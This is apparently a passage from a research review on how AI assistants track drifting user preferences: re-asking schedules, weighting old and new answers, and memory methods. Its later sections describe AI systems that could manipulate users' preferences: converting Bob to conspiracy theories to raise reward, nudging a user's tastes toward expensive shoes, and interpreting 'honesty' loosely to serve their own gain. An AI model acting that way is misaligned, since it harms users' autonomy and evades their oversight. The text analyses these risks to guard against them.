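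At a constant rate of decay, an answer can save at most u/k in total, so a question isn't worth asking if its burden is greater than that. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, study the same problem for the first time an assistant asks about something. They recommend asking when the expected number of later uses exceeds the burden of the question divided by the gain per use. If a question about plane seats has a burden of 0.15 and the answer improves each booking by 0.05, the answer makes up for the question after three bookings, but an assistant that considered only the current booking would never ask.

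In the paper's simulated web tasks, about a third of the valuable missing preferences were of this kind across 20 tasks. A method that considered only the current task asked about 5% of these, and the paper's method asked about 80%. But asking about every unknown preference left users worse off than asking about none.

The square-root rule can extend their formula to account for answers going out of date. If the user books four flights a year, knowing her seat preference is worth 0.2 a year. With an annual stability of 0.94, the assistant should ask again after about five years.

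### Combining old and new answers

When the user gives a new answer, the assistant could replace the old one or average the two. Write σ² for the variance in people's true preferences, σe² for the variance of the errors in their answers, and r for the true stability between the two occasions. The new answer alone has an average squared error of σe². Averaging the answers halves that to σe²/2, but adds σ²(1 − r)/2 because the preference may have changed since the first answer. The average is therefore more accurate whenever

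r > 1 − σe²/σ²

This threshold is about 0.18 when reliability is 0.55, which is typical of a short measure of values, and 0.75 when reliability is 0.8, which is typical of a good personality questionnaire. The calculation assumes that the two answers are equally reliable, that their errors are unrelated and that the group's average hasn't changed.

Part of the benefit comes from averaging pulling extreme answers, which tend to contain more error, towards the middle. This happens regardless of the old answer's age. It doesn't help if the assistant only needs to know how users rank against one another, so the thresholds for ranking are higher. The last two columns use these higher thresholds.

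| Reliability | Threshold for accuracy | Threshold for ranking | Oldest answer worth averaging, s = 0.98 | Oldest answer worth averaging, s = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 22 years | 7 years |
| 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 17 years | 6 years |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 10 years | 3 years |

Even on the stricter test, most old answers are worth keeping for years, except those about goals that have ended.

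A weighted average of old and new answers does better than a plain one. The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy readings, calculates the weights. It keeps an estimate of the preference and a measure of its uncertainty. The uncertainty grows over time, and the greater it is, the more weight the filter gives to the next answer. If answers have a reliability of 0.65 and annual stability is 0.98, a user's second answer gets 44% of the weight when it comes three years after the first, and only 51% when it comes ten years after.

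If she answered every year for a long time, the newest answer would get only 22% of the weight, and each older one would get about three-quarters as much as the one after it. An answer would lose half its weight every two and a half years, although the preference has a half-life of 34 years. How quickly to discount old answers therefore depends on how noisy the answers are and how many newer ones there are, as well as how quickly the preference changes.

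Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LATTE*, work out a similar trade-off for a preference that drifts steadily in one direction. The average of all past observations lags behind the drift, while the latest observation is more current but noisier. With ten past observations, their formulas imply that the average is better than the latest observation if the drift per step is less than about 18% of the typical error in one observation.

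The researchers tested this on Amazon reviews of books, films and music. They predicted how each user's next review would differ from similar users' reviews of the same item, had a language model write the review using that prediction, and scored how much the generated review overlapped with the real one.

| Prediction based on | Overlap with the real review |
|---|---|
| The latest review only | 0.222 |
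| A mix of the latest review and the average | 0.235 |
| The plain average of all past reviews | 0.240 |
| A small neural network that reads the reviews in order | 0.259 |

Using only the latest review gave the worst results, and giving it extra weight was worse than taking a plain average. The neural network's success suggests that the order of reviews matters if a system can learn to use it. But the test measured how people write as well as what they like, so the advantage may be different for preferences alone.

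### Learning methods for drifting preferences

The simplest way to train a model on drifting preferences is to give older data less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) does this for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of responses without first fitting a reward model. It multiplies each comparison's weight by a constant slightly below 1 for every time step since the comparison was made. This method beat standard training when preferences drifted and matched it when they didn't. The drift was simulated, for instance by switching from one automated rater to another partway through the data, so the results don't show how quickly to reduce the weight of real people's older preferences.

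A uniform discount also throws away information about preferences that haven't changed. A user who starts to want longer answers may still care just as much about accuracy. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a method that forgets selectively. The system chooses which of several language models' responses to show a user, and it keeps an uncertainty estimate for each feature of a response. When its prediction error is larger than usual for that user, it raises the uncertainty for the features involved and starts to try alternatives, but keeps the rest of what it has learned.

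In tests on PRISM's users with simulated changes in preference, the system scored 4 points higher than a simpler system that always showed the response it expected the user to like best, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as the simpler system. But real preferences usually change more slowly than the simulated ones, and a single bad prediction is enough to trigger forgetting, which happened in about 40% of interactions. PRISM's raters are so inconsistent that noise must have caused many of these triggers. The system recovers because later ratings restore its certainty, but an assistant that asked users a question each time would soon annoy them.

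Other methods store preferences as text or a few simple scores. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) tracks five features of style, such as tone and length. It combines an average over recent conversations with a long-term average, and changes the assistant's instructions when it detects a shift. *HyperTrace* (2026) keeps several descriptions of what the user might want, such as "concise implementation details" or more cautious wording. After each choice the user makes, it gives more weight to the descriptions that predicted the choice. This suits a user who has given one surprising answer, because the system can give weight to a new explanation without deleting the old one. *HabitusMem* stores each belief about a user together with the evidence for it, where it applies and whether it still holds.

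*DynamicMem* (2026) tested five memory systems on simulated users whose lives changed over 15 months, and none was good at both keeping what was still true and replacing what had changed. The features that helped a system keep stable facts tended to stop it from correcting facts that had changed. Gradual revision worked best for habits and preferences, while facts such as an employer's name needed to be overwritten. An assistant therefore has to decide what kind of entry it is updating before choosing how to update it.

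All of these methods work best when the reason for a changed answer is known. Keswani and colleagues point out that giving recent choices more weight is appropriate if people have really changed, while random inconsistency calls for methods that resist noise. They suggest asking people for reasons and showing some people where their answers conflict. An assistant might resolve an ambiguity that months of ratings can't by asking, "Last year you wanted blunt feedback and today you asked me to be gentle. Is that a general change?"

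### The case against asking

Carroll and colleagues model an AI that can change people's preferences as well as measure them. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he came to believe in them, he would want to see them all the time. The first one scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that maximizes the total score, judging each step by what Bob wants at that moment, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

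Asking often can create the same incentive if the system has to serve each new answer. A record that never changes removes that incentive but can lock people into their old preferences. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system recorded his preferences, its best strategy would be to keep him a believer and win him back if he lost interest. Asking him again might not help, because he would say he wanted to stay as he was. Serving the old record could also make someone miserable. In another example, Derek dreams of becoming a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

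Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could serve when preferences change.

| Objective | Which preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | The AI can gain by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | The AI can use any influence the person later approves of |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | The AI may stop the person from changing, or make them unhappy |
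| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help the person develop further, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may be able to do very little |
| Myopic reward | Those that apply to the next step only | The AI plans badly and may still choose clickbait |
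| Privileged reward | One set that somebody judges to be correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, none of which may judge the AI worse than inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" finds that every objective it considers either allows influence that people might not want or is too cautious to be practical. Most existing systems weren't designed with this choice in mind, but they resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are close to real-time reward, which judges each moment by the preferences a person has at that moment. Standard training on human feedback is closer to final reward, which uses the preferences a person ends up with, because raters judge a response after it has had a chance to persuade them.

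The square-root rule can roughly account for the risk of manipulation. If m is the expected harm per question from the system influencing the answer, the best interval becomes √(2(c + m)/(uk)). When m is three times c, the burden of asking, the interval doubles. Nobody has measured m, but it is presumably small for an assistant that earns nothing from its user's choices and large for one that sells things.

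Kanwal and Tran reply that influence is unavoidable and often good, so the aim should be to limit it. They criticise ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, because it would often recommend that the AI do nothing. They would instead compare how a person's preferences develop with the AI to how they develop under a baseline, such as no AI or, for a student, a human tutor. They would limit the size of the difference and how fast it grows. They also want people to endorse the results in hindsight.

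They leave the size of the limits open, and measuring the difference would be hard. The panel studies described earlier could be a starting point. An annual stability of 0.98 means a typical person moves about 0.2 standard deviations in a year without an AI's influence. A shift of that size in one user is therefore no evidence of manipulation. It would be much more suspicious if thousands of users shifted that far in the same direction, especially if similar people who didn't use the system hadn't moved.

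The wording of a question also affects the answer. In research that Kanwal and Tran cite, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. An assistant that writes its own questions could therefore change the record through wording alone. Using the same neutral wording each time would reduce this risk and make the answers easier to compare.

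### Three compromises

One compromise is to keep the user's values fixed and update only their tastes. Values usually change slowly enough that a delay in updating them matters little. At an annual stability of 0.98, true stability is still 0.90 after five years. Changing a value also affects many more decisions than changing a taste, so a system could do more harm by influencing the user's values. These are better reasons than the usual one, that tastes change faster, which has little support after correcting for measurement error.

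A system can undermine a value without editing its entry in the record. For example, a shopping assistant that has to respect its user's wish to live simply could still build up her taste for expensive shoes, one purchase at a time. Kanwal and Tran suggest limiting how far an AI may increase conflict between different layers of a person's preferences. Here, the assistant would check new tastes against the user's fixed values and ask her about any conflict. Dividing preferences into layers also works badly for people in their early twenties, whose values change faster, and for entries that could belong in either layer.

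Another option is to let only the user or a third party start an update. This stops the assistant from choosing a convenient moment, such as just after it has talked the user into something. Users will tend to ask for updates too late, though. A third party, such as an independent service that sends the same questions every two years, would avoid this and could word the questions neutrally. Neither arrangement prevents the assistant from influencing the user between updates. If it has spent two years encouraging a user's belief in conspiracy theories, the independent service will still record that belief.

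The third compromise is to ask after events, which suits goals better than traits. The assistant also has to work out what else an event affects. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that searches for related memories whenever it stores something new, so that a broken leg could lead it to recheck an old entry about cycling to work. A run of poor predictions can also serve as an event. But an assistant that suggests only curry will get few signs that its user would now prefer something else, so it needs to offer an alternative now and then, or ask.

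An assistant could combine the three options by updating its record of tastes as it goes, asking about goals after events, and leaving values to a scheduled review by someone else, with the user free to correct anything at any time. The assistant would still have some influence over the user's tastes and goals, so this approach seems best suited to assistants with no financial interest in what their users want.

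### Fixed values and new cases

Another objection to keeping a fixed record of values is that even a value that never changes doesn't settle how it applies to a new case. A user who recorded that honesty matters more to her than success may later ask her assistant to write a job application in her voice. Whether that is dishonest depends on what she means by honesty, and she may never have thought about that.

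People can also change how they apply a value without changing how important they say it is. Someone might rate kindness to animals 6 out of 7 at both 30 and 40, but only at 40 think it applies to fish. The retest correlation would not show this change, and an assistant that relied on the old meaning would plan meals that no longer fit the person's values.

More detailed rules help only up to a point. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts principles that judges use to interpret laws, such as reading a text as a whole and assuming a repeated word keeps the same meaning. Using these principles could make an AI interpret its rules more consistently. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's point that rules of interpretation are general rules that need interpreting too. It recommends supplementing an AI's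 written principles with human decisions on particular cases.

A personal assistant could do the same on a small scale. Alongside the user's general preference that "honesty matters more than success", it could store her specific decisions that it may correct her grammar but may not claim experience she lacks. When a new case is unlike any of these, the assistant should ask her about that case rather than about how much she values honesty. A single answer about a borderline case is unreliable, so the assistant would do better to ask about a few similar cases before treating any answer as a precedent.

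Leaving interpretation entirely to the assistant would bring back the problem that fixing values was meant to solve. If the assistant benefits when its user gets more interviews, it can gain by interpreting "honesty" loosely, without changing the record. The user or an independent reviewer therefore needs to check how the assistant applies a fixed value, even in years when nobody asks the user about the value itself.
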